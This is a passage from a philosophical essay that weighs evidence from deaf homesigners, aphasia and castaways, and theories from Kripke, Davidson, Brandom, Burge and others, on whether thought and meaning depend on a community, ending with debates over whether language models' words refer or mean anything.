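The homesigners estimated about as well as the hearing adults but fell behind when the others could count. Yet they seemed to understand that a set has an exact size. The experimenter put objects in a box, showed the number on her fingers, and then changed the contents or just stirred them. If the number had stayed the same, the homesigners repeated the original gesture on 97% of trials. If it had changed, they never repeated it and nearly always adjusted their fingers in the right direction, but they lacked a reliable way of finding the new number.

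They had even worked out part of a method for counting. When they could see the objects, they matched a finger to each one, but none of them thought to do this when the experimenter knocked on their fists, where it would have helped most. They also handled money well, and could compare nine 10-unit coins with a 100-unit note. So they had learned some number skills from living in a culture that uses exact numbers, but they had not learned a general way of counting.

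Spaepen and colleagues allow that people might learn exact counting through tallies, written numerals or an abacus instead of through language. They also compare the homesigners with the Pirahã of Brazil, who have a language and a full social life but no exact words for large numbers, and who make similar errors. So exact counting takes more than living in a society. A person has to learn a particular technique from people who have it, and it took a society to invent that technique.

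*Spatial and numerical abilities without a complete natural language* (Hyde, Winkler-Rhoades and colleagues, 2010) found that a 13-year-old deaf child who had received little language since late infancy was proficient in many areas of number and geometry. But *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that learning a first language late impairs children's grasp even of small quantities, which supposedly needs no language.

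### Understanding that someone else is wrong

In Nicaragua, researchers can also compare people with different amounts of language. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* reports that deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another before the 1970s. A school in Managua opened to the public in 1979 and had 251 deaf pupils by 1983. The first pupils created a common sign language from the gestures each had used at home. Younger children then learned this language from them and made it richer.

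Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, tested whether signers from both generations could predict that someone would act on a false belief. As Scientific American describes the task, pictures showed two boys putting a toy under a bed, then one boy leaving and the other moving the toy. Participants completed the story by choosing a picture of the returning boy looking either under the bed or in the new place.

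Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and did not show an understanding of false belief. Over the two years of the study, some signers' language developed, along with their understanding of false belief. *Language promotes false-belief understanding* concludes that learning language improves this understanding beyond what social experience contributes. That seems plausible, since the adults who did not show it had decades of social experience. But people who learn signs for "think" and "know" also begin to talk more about what others think and know, and the study cannot separate the effect of the words from that of the conversations. Vygotsky would not have wanted to separate the two, and Tomasello can also accept the result if conversation is where people most often discover that they see a thing differently.

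The improvement among adults also shows that people don't always have to learn an ability in childhood, even if they need to be around other people to learn it.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, removed most of the language from the test. Each participant chose the plate with four cookies as the best of three plates, then discovered that those four cookies were fake. A second person who had not seen any of this then came in, and the participant earned money by predicting that person's choice. In another version, a matchbox turned out to contain a key. The participants were four homesigners, six first-generation signers and eight unschooled hearing adults.

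None of the homesigners predicted correctly in either version. With the cookies, three of the six signers and four of the eight hearing adults did. With the matchbox, only one signer and three hearing adults did. The homesigners had no trouble with related tasks that involve pictures rather than beliefs. They could tell what another person saw from across the table, and they knew that a developing photograph would show the duck that had been on the chair rather than the truck that had replaced it.

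The homesigners' failure is striking, but only four were tested. If each had the same 50% chance of passing the cookie test as the hearing adults, all four would fail about 6% of the time. In the matchbox test, where the hearing adults' pass rate was three in eight, all four would fail about 15% of the time. They may also be the same four people who took the number tests, since the sexes and ages match. Half of the hearing adults, who had spoken Spanish all their lives, also failed the cookie test. Presumably they knew that people can be mistaken, so failing the test does not show that someone lacks the idea.

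*Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (Begby, 2023) questions whether such tests reveal a real deficit. The Transmitter points out that toddlers often look towards the place where a mistaken person will search while giving the wrong answer aloud, and that nobody had tested the Nicaraguan signers for this implicit understanding. However, *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* notes that deaf children's language ability predicts their success even on tests that require hardly any language, which makes it less likely that those who fail simply misunderstood the instructions. Language probably helps people develop an explicit understanding of belief, but the evidence is too limited to say that nobody could develop it without language.

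In *A Man Without Words* (1991), the sign language interpreter Susan Schaller describes meeting a deaf Mexican man, whom she calls Ildefonso, in Los Angeles when he was 27. He had never learned a language, and at first he copied her signs without realising that they stood for anything. She began to teach an imaginary pupil in an empty chair while he watched. Eventually he understood that the sign for a cat meant a cat, and wanted signs for everything in the room. He had supported himself by working before he met her, so he could evidently plan and learn from experience. But nobody tested his reasoning before he learned to sign, and his teacher's description isn't enough to establish how he thought.

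### Losing language or company as an adult

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews cases of adults with severe aphasia, the loss of language through a stroke or other brain injury. Some of these people can barely understand or produce a sentence, yet they can do mathematics, plan, reason about causes and work out what another person believes. Brain scans of healthy adults are consistent with this, since the areas that respond to sentences are largely inactive during all these kinds of thinking.

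Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two people with aphasia so severe that they could not reliably tell who did what to whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". In each problem, they saw one list of numbers turn into another and had to find the rule, such as reversing the order. One found 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, scores that did not differ significantly from those of people without brain damage. Both also scored well above the average for their age on a test of completing patterns. The researchers could not give them verbal syllogisms, so the evidence on pure deduction comes from brain scans of healthy people. Two patients is a small sample, but a single person who reasons well without language is enough to refute the claim that all adult reasoning needs it.

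This is a problem for part of Vygotsky's theory. If the girl packing her bag still thinks by silently talking to herself, losing language should damage her thinking. A follower of Vygotsky could reply that inner speech becomes so abbreviated that it no longer needs grammar, but then it is unclear why it would count as speech.

The aphasia evidence is less of a problem for his claim about childhood, because the people studied had decades of language behind them. Kean and colleagues say their results do not bear on how children learn to reason. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that teaching children words can help with certain problems, as when an experimenter calls the bigger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby" to draw attention to size. They also accept that children deprived of language suffer harm and delays, but point out that such children can still learn mathematics and reason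 about chains of causes, and that the brain's language areas are already separate from those for reasoning in young children. This is good evidence against the claim that reasoning as such depends on learning a language.

A castaway lives without company but has already learned a language. Alexander Selkirk, a Scottish sailor in his late twenties, spent more than four years alone on a Pacific island from 1704. Woodes Rogers, the captain whose expedition rescued him, reported that he had made clothes from goatskins and new knives from iron hoops, and had tamed cats to keep the rats off him at night. Selkirk was so out of practice at speaking that the crew could hardly understand him, but his judgement was evidently still sound, because Rogers made him a mate.

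Selkirk's fluency showed some ongoing dependence on other people, while his practical reasoning showed little or none over four years. This does not show that he could have learned to reason alone, because he had learned to reason among other people before he was isolated. To test whether an ability needs company or language to develop, researchers have to study people who lacked one or the other before acquiring that ability, such as Genie and the homesigners.

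The standard argument's premise that language, reasoning and moral judgement depend on social embeddedness is therefore better supported for some abilities than for others, if "depend" means that people need society to develop them. A conventional language has to come from other people, and exact counting seems to as well. Much other reasoning develops with very little language, though usually more slowly, and nobody has shown how much of it would develop without other people. None of these studies tested moral judgement directly. But telling a lie from an honest mistake requires knowing what the speaker believed, so a person who had trouble understanding others' false beliefs would probably have trouble with some moral judgements too.

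## Whether thinking about something requires a community

Evidence about homesigners and castaways shows what people need in order to gain or keep an ability. It cannot settle whether having the ability partly consists in being related to other people in some way, as a registrar's power to marry couples does. Several philosophers think that meaning and believing are like that power, so that a thought about a kettle is about the kettle partly because of how the thinker is related to other people. If they are right, a mind that had never had anything to do with others would have no thoughts about anything.

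Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. Social accounts of it mostly start from the fact that words and thoughts can be wrong, as when a child calls a fox a dog. For this to be a mistake, something must determine what the child's word applies to, and philosophers disagree about whether that has to involve other people.

### Plus and quus

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the problem in his remarks on what it is to follow a rule, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Saul Kripke turned those remarks into an explicit argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Blackburn points out in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984) that Kripke was careful not to endorse the argument.

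Suppose Maria has done many additions, but only with numbers below 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "+" she has always meant quus rather than plus. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines quus like this:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every addition Maria has done fits quus as well as plus. Both functions give 112 for 56 and 56, for example, but for 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. So if Maria meant quus, she should say 5 to be faithful to her past use. Kripke admits that the suggestion that she meant quus is "absolutely wild", but if it is false, something about Maria ought to make it false.

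She might reply that she learned a general method, such as pushing two heaps of marbles together and counting them all. But the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant a procedure that gives 5 whenever either heap contained 57 marbles or more, and he can reinterpret whatever words she uses to explain "count" in the same way. A feeling or mental picture that came with each addition wouldn't help either, since it could also have come with quus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic even allows her perfect access to everything she has ever done and thought. The problem therefore seems to be that there was no fact about what she meant, rather than that she has forgotten it.

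A popular answer is that Maria meant plus because she was disposed to give sums, even for numbers nobody had asked her about. Kripke objects that her dispositions don't cover every number. Some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in, and a new version of quus could differ from plus only for those. People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who always forgets to carry, and so says that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions settle what he means, he is correctly working out some other function, rather than adding badly. Kripke's last objection is that Maria's dispositions determine what she would say, but not what she should say if she means plus.

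Blackburn thinks dispositions can explain more than this. A glass is disposed to break if it hits a rock near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. Maria might be disposed in the same way to accept whatever answer she would reach by repeating her usual steps often enough. Paul Boghossian has replied that the glass would still be the same sort of glass near Alpha Centauri, whereas Maria might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat the world chess champion, but that doesn't show she has any talent for chess now. Blackburn has a better answer about mistakes, which is that people are disposed to withdraw some answers when they check them. These further dispositions can help show which function someone was trying to compute. But he agrees with Kripke that no disposition explains what it is to be faithful to a past meaning.

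The argument for a community then goes:

1. If Maria meant plus and not quus, something must make this so.
2. Nothing about Maria, considered on her own, makes it so.
3. Maria did mean plus.
4. Therefore her meaning plus has something to do with her place among other people.

Kripke explains the last step with a view he attributes to Wittgenstein. He stops looking for a fact about Maria and instead describes when people are entitled to say that she means plus. They may say so if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes are not bizarre. These judgments are useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the same way. If Maria were considered entirely alone, she could not fall short of anyone's standard, so whatever seemed right to her would be right.

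Blackburn replies that the sceptic can ask a community the same question he asked Maria. A community has also done only finitely many sums, so its members might all have meant quus, or each might have meant a different function, with differences that have not yet shown up in their answers. Blackburn compares the members of a community to the successive stages of one person's life. If there is a puzzle about how Maria can follow the same rule today as she did yesterday, the same puzzle arises about how she can follow the same rule as her neighbour.

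Agreement could answer the sceptic if it were itself the standard of correctness, but Blackburn says that judgements don't work that way. If everybody began to say that 68 + 57 is 5, Maria would still be right to say 125. In an orchestra with no score, by contrast, a player who hits C sharp while everyone else plays a chord of C major is wrong because she clashes with the others. The community may treat its members as meaning plus without claiming that some further fact justifies this, but then Maria can treat herself in the same way. Wright (1984) also holds that the community does no better than the lone speaker as far as objective meaning goes.

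Another weakness of Kripke's solution is that it requires a rule about when people may say that someone means plus. The sceptic can ask what makes it the case that people follow this rule rather than a variant of it. So the theory seems to need a fact about rule-following, although it denies that there are any. Some philosophers also reject the demand to explain what Maria *should* say. They accept that "dog" is true of dogs and false of foxes, but deny that this creates a duty to use the word in any particular way.

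### A person alone since birth

Kripke's conclusion seems to imply that a person who has never met anyone cannot follow rules. Blackburn discusses an example of Michael Dummett's in which a Robinson Crusoe, alone since birth, finds a Rubik's cube and learns to solve it. He can solve it whenever he likes, though he may need diagrams he has drawn. It is natural to say that he follows rules and sometimes misapplies them.

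Kripke allows people to say this, but thinks that in saying it they take Crusoe into their community and apply their own criteria to him. Blackburn answers that people apply their own criteria to anything they describe. They do so when they say there is a tree on the island, but the tree was there whatever they thought about it.

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued that Kripke had misread Wittgenstein. On their reading, it must be possible for others to learn a rule, but nobody else need have learned it. Colin McGinn similarly took Wittgenstein's remark that obeying a rule is a custom to mean that someone must obey the rule on many occasions, not that many people must obey it. Norman Malcolm defended the community reading against these critics, and denied that someone who had always been alone could follow rules at all. Azzouni (2010) notes in *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility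 of Private Rule-Following* that philosophers have also taken the paradox to undercut the idea that a Crusoe could do mathematics on his own.

Boghossian's objection doesn't depend on how we read Wittgenstein. Kripke's solution gives a condition for describing someone as meaning addition by "plus", and Boghossian points out that this condition need not mention a community. For example, people might describe anyone this way who has so far answered most addition problems with the sum. Comparing answers with others doesn't reliably expose mistakes either. If a cow looks like a horse on a dark night, most of the neighbours will also call it a horse.

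Crusoe needs a difference between seeming right and being right, and the cube gives him one, because he can think he has solved it when he hasn't. A sceptic can still ask which rule he was trying to follow, or even whether he was trying to solve the cube, but the sceptic can ask the same about a whole society. The rule-following argument therefore shows that it is hard to explain how anyone means anything, but not that belonging to a community makes this easier to explain.

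### Davidson's triangle

The American philosopher Donald Davidson also thought that meaning was social, but not because a speaker has to use words as others do. In *The Second Person*, an essay in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson 2001), he imagines a world with only two speakers, one of Sherpa and one of English, who could still understand each other. For Davidson, a speaker makes a mistake when he fails to be understood as he intended, whether or not he talks like his neighbours. But the speaker does need a second person, and Davidson gives two arguments for this.

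Davidson's argument about objects begins with a dog that salivates when a bell rings. People say that the dog responds to the bell, but they could also say that it responds to the vibrating air near its ears or to the signals in its nerves, since the bell affects the dog only through these. The same problem arises for a child who learns to say "table" when she sees one. Davidson's answer is that her teacher finds tables similar and also finds the child's utterances similar. A line from the child to the cause of her utterance and a line from the teacher to the cause of his own reaction meet at the table. Davidson calls this triangulation. For the child to think about tables, she must also react to the teacher's reactions, and the two must eventually communicate.

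1. A thought is about a table only if something picks the table out from the thought's other causes.
2. Nothing about a single creature picks it out.
3. A second creature, reacting to the same table and to the first creature, does.
4. Therefore a creature needs a second one in order to think about tables.

The conclusion that thinking about something requires a community follows only if nothing but a second creature could determine which of a thought's causes the thought is about. It is also doubtful that a second creature does this well. When two people hear a church bell, the swing of the clapper and the ringer's pull on the rope are also shared causes of their thoughts. Something else has to determine that they are thinking about the bell, perhaps their interests, and a lone creature has interests too.

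Davidson's analogy with triangulation also counts against him. He says that if he were bolted to the ground, he could tell the direction of many things but not their distance, and that being free to move lets him triangulate. That is true, but one surveyor can take both bearings by walking from one spot to the other. Similarly, a creature that sees a table, walks round it and bumps into it detects the same object in several ways, while the patterns in its eyes and skin keep changing.

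Davidson's other argument is about error. He asks what it takes to be surprised. Someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket, and finds none, realises that what he believed was false. He must therefore have the idea of a belief as something that can be false. Davidson thinks that a creature incapable of such surprise would have no beliefs. A mouse can tell cats from trees, but it lacks the concept of a cat unless it can make sense of taking something for a cat that isn't one. So his argument is:

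1. To have any beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief, including the idea that a belief may be false.
2. Only a creature that communicates in language can have that concept.
3. Therefore only a creature that communicates in language has beliefs.

Davidson's support for the second premise is incomplete, as he admits. He holds that communication would be enough to give someone the idea of a world that is the same for everybody, but he cannot show that nothing else would be. He also discusses Donald Weiss's example of Arthur, a highly intelligent dog-like creature from another planet who hatches on Earth and lives alone while people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day Arthur heats a new kind of metal and finds that he cannot hammer it flat. He tries again, paces about, and sits motionless for a quarter of an hour. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds.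 Davidson grants that if Arthur is surprised he has beliefs, but objects that Weiss's description assumes that he is surprised. Perhaps it does, but it is hard to see what more Arthur could do to show surprise without speaking.

The first premise is also open to doubt. Young children talk a good deal before they can say that someone else has a false belief. And even if the homesigners who failed false-belief tests lacked the concept of belief, it would be strange to conclude that they had no beliefs about the money they handled.

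*Davidson's Semantic Externalism* (Verheggen, 2018) emphasises that Davidson's approach assumes throughout that meaning is essentially public. This assumption requires only that a suitable observer *could* work out what a speaker means. Arthur's observers could perhaps do that from behind the mirror, without ever meeting him.

### Swampman

Davidson also imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp, breaking up his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices any difference. Davidson holds that Swampman means nothing by "house", because he did not learn the word from houses or from people who talked about them. In his view, Swampman also cannot recognise friends he has never met, and has no thoughts at all.

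On this view, Swampman lacks thoughts only because of his origin, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote is fake only because of its origin. Davidson adds in a footnote that Swampman would begin to think about houses and people after enough dealings with them. This makes the verdict rather hard to believe, because the same sentence would be meaningless at first and meaningful some months later, with no change that Swampman could notice.

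Even those who accept that Swampman has no thoughts should not count this as evidence for triangulation, because he lacks a history with houses, trees and water as well as with other people. To tell which lack matters, we need to consider a creature that has a long history with things but none with people. Arthur is such a creature, and it is much less obvious that he has no thoughts.

Triangulation also requires less society than the word "community" suggests. Two creatures are enough, and Davidson's own requirement is about how thoughts got their content. His argument therefore allows that someone who had acquired a language with one companion could go on thinking after the companion died.

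### Keeping score

Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, set out a more thoroughly social theory in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He thinks that to understand a claim is to know what follows from it, what would justify it and what it rules out. A parrot that says "red" whenever it sees something red doesn't understand the word, because it doesn't know what follows from something being red. Someone who makes a claim, he says, commits to it and to its consequences, and may or may not be entitled to that commitment. Other people keep track of the speaker's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

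Suppose Ruth and Sam have been out picking mushrooms. Ruth holds one up and says that it is a chanterelle. Sam's score for her changes as they talk:

| What happens | What Sam takes Ruth to be committed to | Whether he takes her to be entitled |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth says the mushroom is a chanterelle | It is a chanterelle, a fungus, and safe to eat | Yes, because she has picked them for years |
| Sam notices blade-like gills, which chanterelles lack, and asks how she knows | The same | Not unless she can explain the gills |
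| Ruth admits that she went by the colour and takes it back | Nothing about which kind it is | The question no longer arises |

After Ruth's first remark, Sam was entitled to tell the cook that the mushroom was a chanterelle and to refer any doubts to Ruth. After her last remark, he has lost that entitlement and should warn the cook if he has already spoken. He counted "safe to eat" among Ruth's commitments because he thinks it follows, even if she never thought of it. Ruth also keeps score for Sam, and her score may differ from the one he would give himself.

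The argument behind this is:

1. To make a claim is to undertake a commitment that has consequences and may need a justification.
2. Commitments and entitlements exist only where people treat one another as having them.
3. A thought has conceptual content only because of its role in making and justifying claims.
4. Therefore conceptual thought depends on a practice in which people keep score on one another.

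Brandom's theory avoids the problem with the orchestra. Nobody has final authority over what is true, not even the majority, and each scorekeeper distinguishes what a speaker takes to be true from what is true. If the whole village calls the mushroom a chanterelle, Sam can still hold that the village is wrong.

The second premise is plausible for promises and assertions, which one person makes to another, but less plausible for private judgements. A solitary naturalist might write in her notebook that a certain mushroom is harmless, fall ill after eating one, and cross the entry out. She has held her earlier self to a claim and withdrawn it, all while alone. Brandom could reply that she is copying a practice that people learn with others. But this is a claim about how the ability arises, and a theory of constitutive dependence needs to show that she couldn't have done it without learning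 from others.

The account may also be circular. To keep score on Ruth, Sam must take her to be committed to something, and that already looks like a thought about Ruth. Brandom replies that treating people as committed starts as a practical skill, as when members of a group punish someone for going where she had no right to go. He doesn't try to explain such norms in terms of anything that is not a norm. This is a legitimate choice, but it means his theory explains how thoughts get their contents only if we already accept that there is a correct way to keep score.

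### Elms and arthritis

Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge make the more modest claim that what a person means by a word can depend on other speakers. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because he relied on speakers who could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Most people use "gold" in the same way, and leave it to chemists to determine what counts as gold.

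Putnam's better-known example doesn't depend on experts. On a distant planet, Twin Earth, the lakes and taps contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A woman there may be just like a woman on Earth in every relevant way, but when she says "water" she refers to the other liquid. The two women mean different things because their lakes contain different liquids, regardless of what their neighbours say.

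Burge's 1979 example depends on how other people use a word. A man who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and experiences, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for some pains in the thigh.

1. In the actual case, the man has a false belief that he has arthritis in his thigh.
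2. In the imagined case, the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, so he has some other belief, which may be true.
3. The only relevant difference between the cases is how other people use the word.
4. Therefore what he believes depends partly on how other people use the word.

Davidson objects to the first premise, using a mistake of his own. He once thought that arthritis had to be caused by calcium deposits. Suppose that he and a better-informed friend both say that Carl has arthritis. Burge would say that they believe the same thing. But someone reporting Davidson's belief to a doctor who was trying to make a diagnosis would need to add that Davidson had calcium deposits in mind. Davidson concludes that the report without this addition is not quite right. Burge can answer that it is true but misleading. This seems at least as natural, since the doctor in Burge's own example corrects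 the patient rather than translating what he says.

Even if Burge is right, the man's neighbours settle only which belief he has, not whether he can have beliefs. He could notice the pain, fear that it would spread, and decide to see a doctor whatever anyone meant by "arthritis". A man who had grown up alone could not have borrowed the word from rheumatologists, but he could have noticed that his knees hurt more in winter. Burge's argument therefore shows that part of the content of some thoughts depends constitutively on a community, but not that thinking itself does.

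### Content without company

If thinking itself doesn't need a community, something else has to explain how a creature's mental state can be about a particular thing, and how it can be wrong. Philosophers have offered several explanations, but each has difficulties.

Fred Dretske's account of thought starts from information. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, whether or not anyone counts them, because in normal conditions the tree would not have that many rings unless it were that old. But a state carries information only when it is accurate, so information alone can't explain how a thought can be wrong. Dretske therefore added the idea of function. When an animal learns, a state inside it may come to control its movements because that state indicates, for example, a predator. The state then has the function of indicating predators and can fail to do so, just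 as a stuck fuel gauge fails to indicate the fuel level.

Dretske also had an answer to Davidson's question about which of a thought's causes it is about. Suppose an animal can detect a predator by sight, smell or sound, and can learn new signs of its presence. The predator is common to all these occasions, but no single pattern at the animal's eyes, nose or ears is. This is a kind of triangulation that an animal can do alone.

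Ruth Millikan based content on biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it is too diseased to do so, because pumping is how past hearts helped their owners survive. She discusses Dretske's example of marine bacteria containing tiny magnets, which in the northern hemisphere point them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would harm them. A bar magnet held nearby can send them up instead. According to Millikan, the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-free water, because ancestral bacteria benefited from following them only when such water was there. On her view, the magnets misrepresent that direction when a bar magnet sends the bacteria up.

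Millikan gave a similar reply to Kripke. A male hoverfly darts after passing females on a course that depends on how the female's image moves across his eye. Many rules would fit every chase that hoverflies have ever made but differ about new ones. Millikan argued that the rule the flies have a function to follow is the one that explains why their ancestors caught females. It is doubtful whether this rules out quus, Kripke's rule that matches addition except with numbers larger than any the person has added. No ancestor benefited from adding enormous numbers, so a defender of Millikan has to show why addition explains past success better than quus, which fits the same cases.

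Jerry Fodor didn't want content to depend on history. He asked why a cow mistaken for a horse on a dark night isn't part of what "horse" means. He answered that cows would not cause anyone to think "horse" unless horses did, whereas horses would still cause the thought if cows never did. So the mistake depends on the correct use, but not the other way round. Critics ask what makes this so, and suspect it is true only because "horse" already means horse.

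John Searle thought the search for such conditions was unnecessary. He held that a map or a sentence is about something only because of how people use it, but that thirst or a belief has "intrinsic intentionality", which the brain produces much as the stomach digests food. He thought meanings are in the head because, as Davidson quotes him, "there is nowhere else for them to be". On this account, social institutions depend on minds that already have intentionality, so the social theorists are wrong to explain intentionality by social institutions. But saying that the brain produces intentionality doesn't explain why one brain state is about the number 125 and another about 5. Kripke had already considered the idea that meaning "plus" is a basic, unanalysable state, and concluded that this was not an explanation.

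These philosophers disagree about whether Swampman can think. On Millikan's theory he has no thoughts because he has no ancestors and so no functions, and on Dretske's he has none because he has learned nothing. Fodor thinks he can think at once, because only what would cause his thoughts now matters. Searle would say the same of anything with the causal powers of a human brain. None of them bases the answer on whether Swampman belongs to a community.

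Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) is the most direct challenge to Davidson. As a friend walks away, her image on the eye shrinks, but she still looks the same size. Vision scientists call this a perceptual constancy, and explain it by saying that the visual system represents her size and distance rather than merely registering the image. Burge argues that many animals, including some insects and spiders, have constancies of this kind. These animals can misperceive size or distance, though they have no language and no idea of error. Burge concludes that Davidson was wrong to think a creature must grasp objective truth to represent objective things. This is consistent with Burge's arthritis argument, because he never claimed that representation requires a community.

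### Which thoughts need other people

Davidson could reply that spiders can tell things apart but have no beliefs. He accepted that a creature without language may sort colours and shapes, learn, and respond to its surroundings in complex ways, and he admitted that we have no good words for the stages between this and thought. Burge also distinguishes perception from belief, so their disagreement is partly about where to begin using the word "thought". But once Davidson allows that a lone animal's perception can be inaccurate, he can no longer argue that a lone mind has nothing to get right or wrong.

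Perception is the clearest case of content that needs no community. Beliefs that guide what a creature does with the things around it, like Crusoe's beliefs about the cube, probably don't need one either. Every argument that they do need one relies on a step nobody has established, such as Davidson's claim that only language gives a creature the idea of error.

The social arguments are stronger for words whose meaning people rely on others to know. Someone can wonder whether her garden has an elm in it without knowing what distinguishes elms, but only if other people do know. These arguments are strongest for things people do to one another with words, such as making assertions. Ruth's statement to Sam was an assertion partly because he could hold her responsible for its truth, and a lone naturalist who says the same sentence aloud has nobody to assert it to.

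Thinking of oneself as possibly mistaken is the hardest case, because the Nicaraguan evidence about understanding false beliefs concerns only whether that understanding needs a community to develop. If "language" includes making assertions and relying on experts, the standard argument is right that language depends on society, even in the constitutive sense. For reasoning, the constitutive claim remains unproven, and the case of a solitary creature that learns from its mistakes counts against it.

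## Whether language models mean what they say

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who message each other through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting patterns, and it learns to predict how each islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and begins to answer one of them. It manages small talk, but then the islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what she can make out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to send.

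Bender and Koller argue that the octopus has learned the form of the messages, meaning which marks tend to follow which, but not how the messages relate to what they are about. They thought the same was true of language models. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, so if the story was a prediction about behaviour, it has failed. Models learn from a great deal of writing about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. But the argument was mainly about understanding, and good advice doesn't settle whether a model understands bears, since enough patterns in text about them might produce the same advice.

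### Joining a chain of use

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) asks whether a model's words can be about things the model knows nothing about. Suppose ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence to a friend. Luke had never heard of Peano until he read the sentence just now in a one-sentence article. The ants haven't said anything about anyone, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

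Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference, because the only thing he believes about Peano is actually true of Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to Luke having learned the name from people whose use of it goes back, speaker by speaker, to Peano himself. The text that trains a model has the same kind of history. If learning from it makes the model part of that community of speakers, the name refers to Peano in the model's output too.

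Philosophers had used the community to show what a lone mind would lack, but here it supports the case that machines mean what they say. The more a community contributes to the meaning of a word, the less each speaker has to contribute, as with Putnam's elms. The octopus learned "bear" from people who use the word for bears, so its messages may be about bears even though it can't help anyone who meets one.

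The argument therefore depends on what counts as joining a linguistic community. Picking up a word from its users doesn't seem to be enough. Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. He concluded that a speaker must intend the name to refer to whoever the others use it for. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such condition has to be easy enough for a young child to meet, and they leave open whether models meet it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against making membership trivial and calls for more experiments on whether models can defer to human speakers in the way Kripke and Putnam required.

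Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with anyone is through a screen that displays messages and sends his replies. He learns to write ordinary English, and he demands to be let out. Most people would presumably accept that he had joined the community and could refer to Peano, which suggests that a speaker doesn't need the senses. But people may accept Izzy because he has a human brain and wants to escape. Madeleine J.'s human brain raised a similar problem for Collins.

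In 2021, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed that a system's word can refer to something without anyone intending it to, because the word can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information about it in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that this picks out the wrong person when many people share a name. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model learned about the name "Muhammad", then a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to the simple version of the theory, but a more careful version could let the conversation help settle who is meant, as it does between people who know two Johns.

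Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the much bolder claim that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. They start from simple observations, such as that it understands a question about the capital of France, and infer the rest of a mind from these. They call it a fallacy to argue that a model is "just" autocomplete, since a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton and is still valuable. They add that odd mistakes don't show that a model lacks a mind, because children make plenty of them. These are fair replies to hasty dismissals, but they give no positive reason to accept the initial observations, and a sceptic will say that ChatGPT produced the right words without understanding the question.

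### Meaning without an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's output has no meaning at all:

1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. Therefore what language models produce is meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the case of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and says that it is a bat. She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention settled which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners would naturally have understood her the other way. The intention needn't be conscious. She only needs to have a concept of the animal that leads her to use the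 word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that when people find a chatbot's reply meaningful, they are in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and that people can still learn things from the reply this way.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second premise partly by saying that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, so nothing inside the model could settle which one it means. This part of their case fails because, as Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, it describes older systems. The networks behind present models compute a different list for each occurrence of a word, depending on the words around it. "Bat" may enter the network as the same numbers in a text about caves and a text about cricket, but the numbers soon differ.

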